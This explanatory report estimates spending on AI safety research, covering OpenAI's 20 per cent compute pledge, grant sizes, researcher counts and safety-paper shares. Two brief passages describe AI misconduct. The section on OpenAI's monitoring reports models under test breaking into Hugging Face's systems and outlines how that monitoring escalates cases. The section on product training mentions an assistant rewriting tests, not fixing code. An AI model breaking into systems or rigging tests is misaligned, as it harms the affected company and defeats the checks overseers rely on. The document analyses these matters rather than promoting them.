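Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured enough compute in 2023 to use 100 units a year, and that its total use then doubled every year. The last three columns show the share of each year's compute that would go to alignment under three readings of the promise.

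| Year | Total use | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

OpenAI's pledge would give alignment only 2.5 per cent of the company's compute in the fourth year, even on the most generous reading. OpenAI could also give the team almost nothing for three years and still meet the pledge on the least generous reading.

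About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised amount of compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

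Several sources thought the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had struggled from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. If so, OpenAI spent even less on the team's compute than the percentage implies, because an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one.

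OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just this team, and that it was still keeping the pledge. The original announcement partly supports the broader reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI had promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment", and its answer to the senators referred to AI safety in general. The wider term could include tests of current products and filters against misuse, which would make the pledge much easier to meet.

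The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time to use the rest of the compute it pledged. It has not published an account that would let outsiders check, so the pledge can't be counted in a total as 20 per cent of any amount. It is good evidence that a promised share of compute means little unless the company also states the total, the timetable and the kinds of work that count.

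### Another 20 per cent, and the companies without a figure

In August 2026 OpenAI published a different 20 per cent figure. Its safety monitoring adds about that much to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI had begun to monitor its riskiest work more closely after models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

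Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI did not mean that a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers went to alignment. Cheap detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to increasingly capable AI agents to investigate. OpenAI requires this monitoring for certain training and tests of its most capable models, and for all use of the model Astra.

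If the monitored work made up 30 per cent of OpenAI's original compute, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total. That is a substantial cost, but the money would go towards running a safety system rather than researching new ones. A broad count of safety spending should include it, while a count of alignment research should exclude it but include what OpenAI spent on developing the method.

Google DeepMind has published no comparable share. McAleese guessed that it had 5 to 20 safety researchers and spent $1.6 million to $15 million a year on them. Those numbers have the same weakness as his estimate for Anthropic, and DeepMind has no prospectus to correct them against because it belongs to a much larger company. Applying Anthropic's 6 per cent to DeepMind or OpenAI would also be a guess, since companies may choose very different shares. Outsiders can count a company's safety publications,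 but these don't show what the research cost.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Those totals would be enough to count world spending, but they would not show whether a particular company had kept a promise.

Dean and Larsen want each company to publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, and pay an outside auditor to check them. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not advancing capability. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen, so it would be harder for a company to pass off a big training run as safety work.

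Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. That might be enough to check whether a company had cut capability research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, as in their example of a slowdown. But if the 6 per cent refers to all compute, the possible error is larger than the entire 4 per cent that goes to non-capability research in their example, so safety spending could still be very uncertain.

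### Is training a well-behaved product alignment research?

Even with perfect records, it would be unclear how to count the largest kind of dual-use work, which is training products to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and give answers people like.

OpenAI's definition of alignment gives a reason to count such training. Xataka reports that OpenAI considers a system aligned if it behaves as its developers intend and keeps responding to human oversight. A programming assistant that does what a customer asks meets at least the first part. Such assistants can also fail in ways that resemble what people fear from much stronger systems, which might find harmful ways to achieve the goals they were given. For example, an assistant that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Training it not to do this gives customers a better tool and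 also addresses a small version of that larger problem.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a similar view after Leike's resignation. Kahn reported that they called for close testing of models in development and for "harmony of safety and capabilities". If safety researchers learn mainly by working on real products, a count that strictly separates safety from capabilities work would leave out some of the most useful research.

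The main argument against counting safety work on today's products as alignment research is that its success may not carry over to human-level AI. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it was already using human feedback to train ChatGPT, and it wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system. People can usually tell whether a chatbot has answered a simple question well, but they may not be able to judge a plan or a large program from a system that knows far more than they do. Training could then reward work that only looks good. The team's experiment with a weak model supervising a stronger one was meant to address this problem, and it would have been alignment research even if it had never improved a product.

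Companies would also pay for much of this training even if they had no concern about human-level AI, because most customers want an assistant that follows their instructions. That is a reason to exclude it from estimates of how much extra effort society makes to reduce the danger. The motive matters less when estimating how much useful knowledge researchers produce, since a discovery can help regardless of why it was funded.

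The most sensible division is between developing a method and applying it. Studying why human feedback fails when the people giving it make mistakes is alignment research, even if a company later uses the findings in a product. Applying an established method to the next version of a chatbot is mostly production. Some projects would still fall in between, because researchers often discover a method's failures while preparing a product for release.

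In practice, both Anthropic's rule and the stricter one from Dean and Larsen exclude most product training from the safety share. A legal minimum for safety compute would give companies a strong reason to prefer a looser rule, because they could then meet the minimum by relabelling training they already do. If such training used another 5 per cent of Anthropic's research compute, counting it would raise the estimate for the first half of 2026 from $356 million to about $650 million without any change in the company's work.

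## How many projects are funded and how much a typical one gets

According to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, half of the AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made up to the end of 2023 were for $257,000 or less. The average was $1.67 million, more than six times as much, because a few grants were far larger than the rest. If Anthropic spends $700 million a year on safety compute, or almost $2 million a day, a $257,000 grant would cover about three hours of that spending.

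### Median and mean

The median is the middle amount in a list of grants ordered by size. The mean, or average, is the total divided by the number of grants. Suppose a fund makes five grants, of $50,000, $100,000, $250,000, $500,000 and $10 million. The median is $250,000 and the mean is $2.18 million, although four of the five recipients got $500,000 or less. If the largest grant were $100 million instead, the mean would rise to about $20 million and the median would not change.

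The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical applicant gets, but multiplying the mean by the number of grants gives the total funding.

| AI safety grants up to the end of 2023 | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $257,000 | $1,670,000 | 6.5 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | $274,000 | 2.7 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $25,000 | not given | |

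The Long-Term Future Fund's grants were small because many went to individuals who were learning the field, changing careers or doing research on their own. The fund's successor began with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That would pay for about 40 grants of $25,000.

Dividing McAleese's total for each fund by its mean grant gives a rough count of the grants it made. Open Philanthropy made about 200 ($336 million at a mean of $1.67 million), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made about 190 ($53 million at a mean of $274,000). Open Philanthropy gave more than six times as much money through about the same number of grants.

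The gap between mean and median gives a rough idea of how concentrated the money is. Grant sizes, like incomes, often come close to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. In such a distribution

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how widely the logarithms spread. Open Philanthropy's ratio of 6.5 gives a σ of about 1.9. Only about one grant in six would then be as large as the mean, and the largest tenth of the grants would account for roughly three-quarters of the money. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest tenth would account for a little over half. Real grants don't follow the curve exactly, so these shares are approximate.

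### Grants made in 2025

The summer version of Manifund's list gave the number of grants that four funders made in 2025. Dividing each funder's total by its number of grants gives its mean grant size.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $409m | $1,810,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $35m | $393,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $10m | $370,000 |
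| Manifund | 234 | $6m | $26,000 |
| All four | 576 | $460m | $799,000 |

Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving, but its total for the year equaled only about three average Coefficient grants. The overall mean of $799,000 is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical grant from any of the four funders. It is less than half of Coefficient's mean and about 30 times Manifund's.

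The list doesn't give the size of each grant, so it can't be used to calculate medians for 2025. If Coefficient's mean was still 6.5 times its median, the median was about $280,000, hardly more than before.

Three other funders on the list, Longview, Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, together gave about $105 million in 2025 but have not published how many grants they made. That money would add 58 grants to the 576 if the average grant were the same size as Coefficient's, or about 4,000 if it were the same size as Manifund's. The total number of grants is therefore much less certain than the total amount of money.

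Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project for the British government's Alignment Project. That range and the average of £450,000 leave the median very uncertain. It could be £50,000, if 31 of the 60 projects got that amount and the other 29 shared the remaining money, or about £820,000, if 29 got the minimum and the other 31 shared the rest equally.

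OpenAI said its contribution would let the fund support more of the projects it had already vetted, without changing how the fund chose them. At the average amount per project, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

### The largest grants

Coefficient Giving says its $160 million grant to Geoffrey Irving's Resolution is the largest it has made for AI safety. More than half of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics, date from 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the amount and says Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first.

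Stan reported in September that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, but Coefficient's 2026 grant to Redwood was for more than $70 million over two years, or more than $35 million a year. Stan may have reported one year's share of that grant, or a different award.

A few grants of this size can greatly raise an average. If Coefficient had made one more grant in 2025, for $160 million, its mean grant would have risen from $1.81 million to $2.51 million. A second extra grant, of $70 million to Redwood, would have brought the mean to $2.80 million, 55 per cent above the original. The median would barely have changed, because adding two grants to the top of a list of 226 shifts the middle by only one place.

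The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI together come to almost $300 million, or 30 per cent of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. A large increase in funding can therefore leave the number of funded groups almost unchanged. Large grants can pay for experiments that many small teams could not afford, but they also make the total depend more on a few decisions. A small group looking for money has little reason to expect a bigger grant when total funding rises this way.

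METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies could lose control of their most advanced agents, reported in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The total combines multiple grants. METR lists many supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and pooled funds at Longview, but it doesn't publish what each gave.

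Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled METR's six-month fundraising total of $71 million and reported annualised commitments of $142 million. That figure would be right only if METR kept raising money at the same rate, and even then it would not be a yearly budget. Donors may have promised the $71 million for several years. METR's website lists just over 25 technical staff apart from its leaders. Even if each cost $1 million a year, including a share of the organisation's other expenses, $71 million would support that team for more than two and a half years. The money may not last that long because METR plans to grow, but the calculation shows that a six-month fundraising total can be very different from annual spending.

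### Grants, organisations and research programmes

People use "project" to mean a grant, the organisation that receives it, or a programme of research, and counts of the three can be very different.

A grant is one award of money, but even grants can be hard to count. Longterm Wiki copies an Open Philanthropy entry of $9.42 million for Redwood that, according to its description, covers four grants. Counting the entry as one grant instead of four raises the average size from $2.36 million to $9.42 million.

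An organisation can have many grants at once. If each of METR's funders lists it as a funded project, adding up the lists would count METR several times. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives the organisation's total for 2025, which is not comparable with the size of one grant. A single grant could also support several groups. Resolution's grant from Coefficient, for example, includes a small budget for regranting, partly to pay for alignment research elsewhere.

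A research programme is a set of studies with a common aim, and it may be one part of an organisation's work or span several organisations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of METR's main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, including a new programme to assess the AI industry's risks regularly. Canary, a programme to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, was shared by METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put Canary's funding at about $38 million, of which METR would get about $17 million. A comparison of typical projects could therefore use $5 million, $17 million or $38 million for METR's work, depending on whether it counts one line of work, METR's share of a joint programme, or the whole joint programme.

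Organisations are usually the best unit for counting independent groups, and programmes for counting research ideas with serious support. Grants are the easiest to count because funders publish them, but they measure funders' decisions more directly than they measure research.

### Surveys of projects to build human-level AI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has published two surveys of "projects" in another sense, meaning teams trying to build human-level AI. Most of the work they counted was therefore capability research. The surveys are *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) and its update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020).

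The surveys drew on web searches, research papers and conference proceedings, and the 2020 survey added the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a team as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, even if it had since disbanded. They recorded seven things about each team, including its country, stated goals, size, any military connections and attention to safety.

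Baum found 45 projects in 2017, and the 2020 survey found 72. Most of that 60 per cent increase came from searching more widely. When Fitzgerald and colleagues went back over the earlier period, they found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the real number had hardly changed. A count of safety grants can also rise simply because funders publish more.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out teams that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, unless those teams explicitly aimed at human-level AI. There were too many such teams to examine individually. They included OpenAI and DeepMind but found no qualifying project at Amazon, Apple or Alibaba. The list therefore covers a small part of AI research in 2020 and is a poor guide to who is closest to human-level AI now.

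They sorted projects by what each had publicly said or done about the safety of human-level AI.

| Attention to safety | Projects active in 2017 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active: work devoted to safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate: accepts that there are safety issues, but has no dedicated work | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive: considers the concerns mistaken | 4 | 4 |
| No position found | 39 | 38 |
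| Total | 70 | 72 |

Three-quarters of the 2020 projects had no visible work devoted to safety. Academic projects did especially little, and many described their aims as purely intellectual. The share of people building human-level AI who ignored safety could differ, because each project counted as one whatever its size. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby, while the largest had more than 100. Some teams may also have worked on safety without saying so in public.

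The surveys give no alignment budget. They measured a project's size mainly by its full-time staff, in bands such as "15 to 30", because funding was often not public. These staff counts covered all work on building human-level AI, not just the safety work. The "active" label also didn't distinguish a company with one safety researcher from a company with fifty. Multiplying the 18 active projects by a typical budget would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

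The surveys also excluded groups that worked on safety without trying to build human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CHAI at Berkeley are central to any count of alignment research, but they appear only in an appendix of other notable projects. The surveys can therefore show how many AI builders take safety seriously, but they leave out much of the research on safety.

### What a median grant pays for

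A researcher-year, one person's full-time work for a year, costs between $300,000 and $600,000 at the rates McAleese used for AI companies. The table shows what grants of different sizes would pay for at those rates.

| Grant | Amount | At $600,000 a year | At $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund median | $25,000 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund median | $100,000 | 2 months | 4 months |
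| Open Philanthropy median | $257,000 | 5 months | 10 months |
| Alignment Project mean | about $600,000 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Open Philanthropy mean | $1,670,000 | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |

Even the median grant from the largest funder would not pay one researcher for a full year at these prices. It usually doesn't need to, because a group can combine grants from several funders, as METR and FAR.AI do. Some of the grants also paid for things other than research salaries, such as courses and prizes.

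Company rates overstate the cost of supporting many of the people who receive small grants. At the $49,000 a year that the American fellowship programme spends on each graduate student, $25,000 pays for about six months and $257,000 for just over five years. A $257,000 grant can support a student's whole doctorate or less than a year of an experienced engineer's work. That difference matters at least as much as the one between the median grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy.

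Rising pay reduces what these grants can buy. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the main limit on METR's work was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising partly limited recruitment because pay at AI companies was "skyrocketing". If an experienced researcher cost $1 million a year, Open Philanthropy's median grant would pay for about three months of their work.

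## Counting researchers and papers instead of money

People and papers are easier to count than money because many research groups that keep their budgets private list their staff on their websites, and researchers put their names on what they publish. Multiplying a headcount by the cost of employing a researcher gives a rough check on the grant totals.

### From 400 people to 1,100

At the end of 2022, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90 per cent range of 200 to 1,000. He explained his method in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time on the problem counted as one. He left out people still training for such work, engineers whose systems might happen to be useful to safety researchers, and people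 whose work on other AI risks could help only indirectly.

Hilton combined three estimates, each with a wide range of its own.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical research | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and staff | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's method, which includes academics | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's first list of organisations | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

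The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. It gives less weight to one very high estimate than an ordinary average does. An ordinary average would have produced a total of about 460. Hilton's previous figure was 300, and he warned that the increase came from two days spent improving the estimate, not from new researchers. One commenter objected to the idea of counting people who work "directly" on existential risk, because many others do research that is technically indistinguishable from theirs.

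McAleese also arrived at 400 people for 2022, 300 of them technical. In September 2025 he published a new count of about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. He counted staff at organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed how many people worked on safety.

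Some of the growth since 2022 comes from a broader list, especially outside technical research, where the count rose fivefold. The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people. McAleese also listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher at the centre thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

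The technical count is more likely to be too low. McAleese counted 10 people at the Berkeley centre CHAI, but a member of its staff put the number at 18. The same person pointed out that the list left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his first version. This reader reasoned that if the new count missed people in the same way, the true number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

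McAleese also attributed the higher past figures to his new model's assumption that every organisation has always been its present size. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The assumption also makes growth look too slow. In the model, technical staff grow by 21 per cent a year, but going from 300 people to 600 in three years requires 26 per cent.

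### Checking the grants against the headcount

At the two yearly costs per researcher used for AI companies, $300,000 and $600,000, the 600 technical researchers would cost between $180 million and $360 million a year. Grants do not pay for all of them, since McAleese's list includes 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and 50 at the UK AI Security Institute.

| Technical researchers | People | At $300,000 each | At $600,000 each |
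|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the list | 600 | $180m | $360m |
| Outside the four companies and the institute | 460 | $138m | $276m |

Even the lower figure for the 460 technical researchers is above McAleese's $111 million total for 2024, which also covers governance, advocacy and training. Cheaper labour explains part of the gap. About 130 of the 460 belong to university groups, where many are probably graduate students. Counting all 130 at $75,000 each, the higher of the two student rates in McAleese's work on universities, would lower the figure to about $109 million. That still leaves only about $2 million of McAleese's total for the 500 people outside technical research. Investors and universities pay for some of the work, but McAleese's tally probably missed some grants too. Coefficient Giving's figure for its own 2024 giving is higher than McAleese's, which also suggests this.

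Manifund's $566 million for 2025 fits the headcount better. Technical research outside the companies and the institute would account for 24 to 49 per cent of that total. This is close to technical research's plausible share on Weiss-Blatt's map, 29 to 47 per cent. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are wide and some of the 2025 grants pay for work in later years.

The check fails for companies. McAleese listed 40 people at Anthropic, who would cost $24 million a year at the higher rate of $600,000 each. The company's safety compute for 2026 is roughly $700 million, or $17.5 million for each of those 40 people, which is about eight times the average compute per Anthropic employee. Anthropic grew a great deal between McAleese's count and 2026. The list also seems to cover only its specialised teams, while the compute figure includes safety work done anywhere in the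 company.

### Where the figure of 1 to 3 per cent comes from

The best-known count of papers appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short article in the journal *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). They wrote that an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are on safety, and used the figure to argue that the world puts far more into making AI powerful than into making it safe. They cited two sources for the figure, both connected with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

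The older source is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* article. Toner and Acharya started from a CSET map that groups scientific papers into clusters based on which ones cite one another. They looked for technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of following a fixed objective.

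Their search had four steps:

1. They chose keywords such as "adversarial example", "human feedback" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it).
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers used a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and kept 13 clusters.
4. They read a random sample of abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant.

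Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers, or about 0.8 per cent of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the AI clusters on the map. Not every paper in the eight clusters was about safety. Counting only the estimated share of relevant papers in each cluster leaves about 12,500, or 0.7 per cent, but Toner and Acharya thought that plenty of other safety papers were scattered through clusters they had excluded.

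Little of this was about human-level AI. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, such as pictures altered to fool an image classifier. Of the three areas, reward learning is the closest to alignment, and its clusters made up only 0.2 per cent of AI papers. Much of that work involved teaching robots by demonstration, and Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit with AI safety.

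The second source is an online almanac from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research using CSET's data. ETO's update *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to the end of 2023, roughly 2 per cent of AI research. The yearly number had more than quadrupled, but AI research as a whole was growing too.

ETO defines safety research as work that aims to make AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment, robustness, monitoring, bias, explanations of a model's decisions and user training. It usually excludes privacy, public policy and philosophical arguments about fairness. CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand using this definition. ETO then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, and kept the rules whose flags were correct at least 74 per cent of the time. It used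 these rules to label many more articles, trained a classifier on the results and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

The observatory's figure falls within the range of 1 to 3 per cent, and Toner and Acharya's falls just below that range. Both figures are based on definitions much broader than the extreme risks that Bengio and colleagues were writing about, so the share of AI papers on keeping control of very capable systems must have been far smaller than 1 per cent.

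Newer data put the share near the top of the range. Tables in ETO's almanac list 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up about a tenth of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in all, of which about 2.8 per cent were on safety. ETO had also changed its underlying data, so some of the rise from 2 per cent may not be real growth.

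These articles come from a much larger group than the one McAleese counted. About 9,400 are published a year, so his 600 technical researchers would each have to write nearly 16 a year to produce them all. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, published 93, more than the chipmaker Nvidia. China accounts for 12 per cent of the articles, but McAleese's technical list has only one Chinese group, of 10 people.

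### Wider definitions and narrower collections

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, uses a wider definition than Toner and Acharya's. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made "distributional shift", in which a system operates in conditions unlike those in its training data, one of their eight kinds of safety risk. Toner and Acharya left the term out of their keywords because researchers use it throughout machine learning.

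They also mapped which terms appeared together in the titles and abstracts of their 383 papers, and found four groups. One concerned people and society, another concerned agents that learn by trial and error without doing damage, and a third concerned deliberate attacks. The fourth concerned ordinary classification, including older methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. They take this range as evidence that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making aircraft, medicines and software reliable. Because the papers are a sample chosen for close reading, they can't be used to calculate a share of all AI research to compare with the 1 to 3 per cent.

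Which publications are searched matters as much as how safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of research on racial harm, counted papers accepted at a set of machine-learning, ethics and other venues. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. AI ethics, which the study counted separately, stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Safety's share at these venues is now well above the almanac's 1 to 3 per cent, which is a share of all AI research and should be quoted as such.

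Counting authors gives a much larger field than counting staff. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 216 keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, with 20,690 authors. Judged by their keywords, 45 per cent of the papers were purely about safety and 46 per cent purely about ethics. Even if only a quarter of the authors worked on safety, there would be more than 5,000 of them, over eight times McAleese's technical count. But a student who helped with one paper counts as much as someone who has worked on alignment for ten years, so multiplying the number of authors by a salary would greatly exaggerate spending.

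### What AI companies publish

Papers are among the few public traces of safety research inside companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted by hand into types of research. It could not include unpublished work or work released in a form other than a paper.

A few papers can also have a large influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five companies with six leading American universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, it credited Anthropic with 62 papers on generative AI and OpenAI with 64. Yet other researchers had cited the safety and reliability work of each of these two companies, and of Google DeepMind, far more than that of any of the universities.

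Neither study shows how much of a company's research is about safety. Lennart Finke tried to measure that in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke gave only the titles to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which estimated how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then used the safety estimate to classify each publication as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety publications had changed.

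Safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, where much of the output was about applications. It fell clearly at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety rested mostly on its work around 2023. The three companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the data do not support a firm ranking.

Readers raised three objections to Finke's method. One was that Finke had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment site, where the company publishes many safety posts that appear nowhere else. Leaving out these posts lowers Anthropic's share, and could produce the whole decline if the company moved more of its safety writing to that site over time. Finke agreed to add the site in a second version.

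Google DeepMind's share is probably too low for another reason. It does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini language models and is free to publish it. Counting those papers makes safety look like a smaller part of its work than it is for the researchers building Gemini.

The third objection, which applies to all the companies, is that they often publish safety research but rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of each. Half its publications would be about safety, though only a tenth of its projects were. Finke had expected successful capability work to appear after about six months, but the reader who raised the objection replied that the leading companies seldom release it at all. If so, searching more websites would not solve the problem. Anthropic's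 own figure of about 6 per cent of research compute has faults, but it is better evidence of how the company divides its effort because it includes unpublished work.

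## Why the totals differ, and what they come to as a share of world GDP

The table sets the main counts side by side, with the rules behind each total.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Promised or paid | Company spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | Organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI | 2016 | Spent (estimate) | Yes | $6.6m |
| 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist giving on AI risk | 2019, mostly a three-year average | Promised | No | $40m |
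| McAleese | Grants on risks from advanced AI | 2024 | Promised | No | $111m |
| Manifund | AI safety giving by the main funders, including policy and training | 2025 | Mostly promised | No | $566m |
| Manifund | The same | 2026 | Expected | No | $1,852m |
| Weiss-Blatt | Money for organisations concerned with existential risk | All years to 2026 | Mixed | No | $2,879m |
| Alignment Project | Grants for alignment and control research | First round | Promised | Only companies' gifts to the fund | about $36m |
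| Estimate from Anthropic's figures | Compute for the company's own safety research | 2026, at the rate of the first half | Spent (estimate) | Nothing else | about $700m |

Weiss-Blatt's total is the largest mainly because it covers more than ten years. The $455 million gap between McAleese's total ($111 million) and Manifund's ($566 million) most needs explaining, because the two are only a year apart. Coefficient Giving's entry is $345 million higher on Manifund's list. Another $105 million comes from Longview, Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which have no entries in McAleese's 2024 table. Together these account for $450 million of the gap, and the remaining changes nearly cancel out.

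The amounts promised and paid can also differ widely. McAleese counted $9.9 million for OpenAI's grants to outside alignment researchers in 2024. Observer reported from tax data that OpenAI's nonprofit paid out only about $7.6 million that year for all purposes, including $950,000 to Berkeley for research on aligning superhuman AI. The company may have paid for the other grants itself, or some of the money may have gone out in another year. Either way, an estimate based on the nonprofit's tax return would be much lower than McAleese's.

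### Three grants and the counts that include them

The same differences appear within single grants. Coefficient Giving's three-year, $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI in September 2025 pays for technical research and, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, also for a governance team, internships and fellowships.

The policy group SeedAI received $1.6 million in March 2025 for general support, including its work on policies for testing AI systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *SeedAI — General Support*. A third grant, of $461,069, went to Training for Good for its running costs and its EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy filed it under potential risks from advanced AI.

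The table applies each count's rules to the three grants, ignoring the year in which the funder made them.

| Rule | FAR.AI | SeedAI | Training for Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | Part | No | No |
| Technical staff multiplied by a salary | Researchers only | No | No |
| Farquhar | Yes | Perhaps part | Perhaps part |
| McAleese | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Manifund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
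| Weiss-Blatt | Yes | Probably | Probably |

McAleese defines AI safety as research, but in practice his count is broader. He names the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy institute, among the recipients of AI safety money, so his definition doesn't necessarily exclude SeedAI.

If grants are counted when they are promised, the three grants add $30.7 million to the year the funder approved them. A strict count that spread FAR.AI's money evenly over the years would include at most $9.6 million a year, and less if it excluded the governance team and the fellowships.

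Training is the hardest of the three to count consistently, because the funder has filed similar courses in different places. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that online courses and research mentorship are funded by a separate team that builds capacity to deal with global catastrophes. A count of grants labeled "AI" could therefore include a fellowship for policy staff but miss a course for alignment researchers.

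Leaving out such courses would miss spending that helps to train researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became the research programme MATS. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A strict count of research spending would exclude that grant, even though it would include the salaries of many of the people the grant helped to train.

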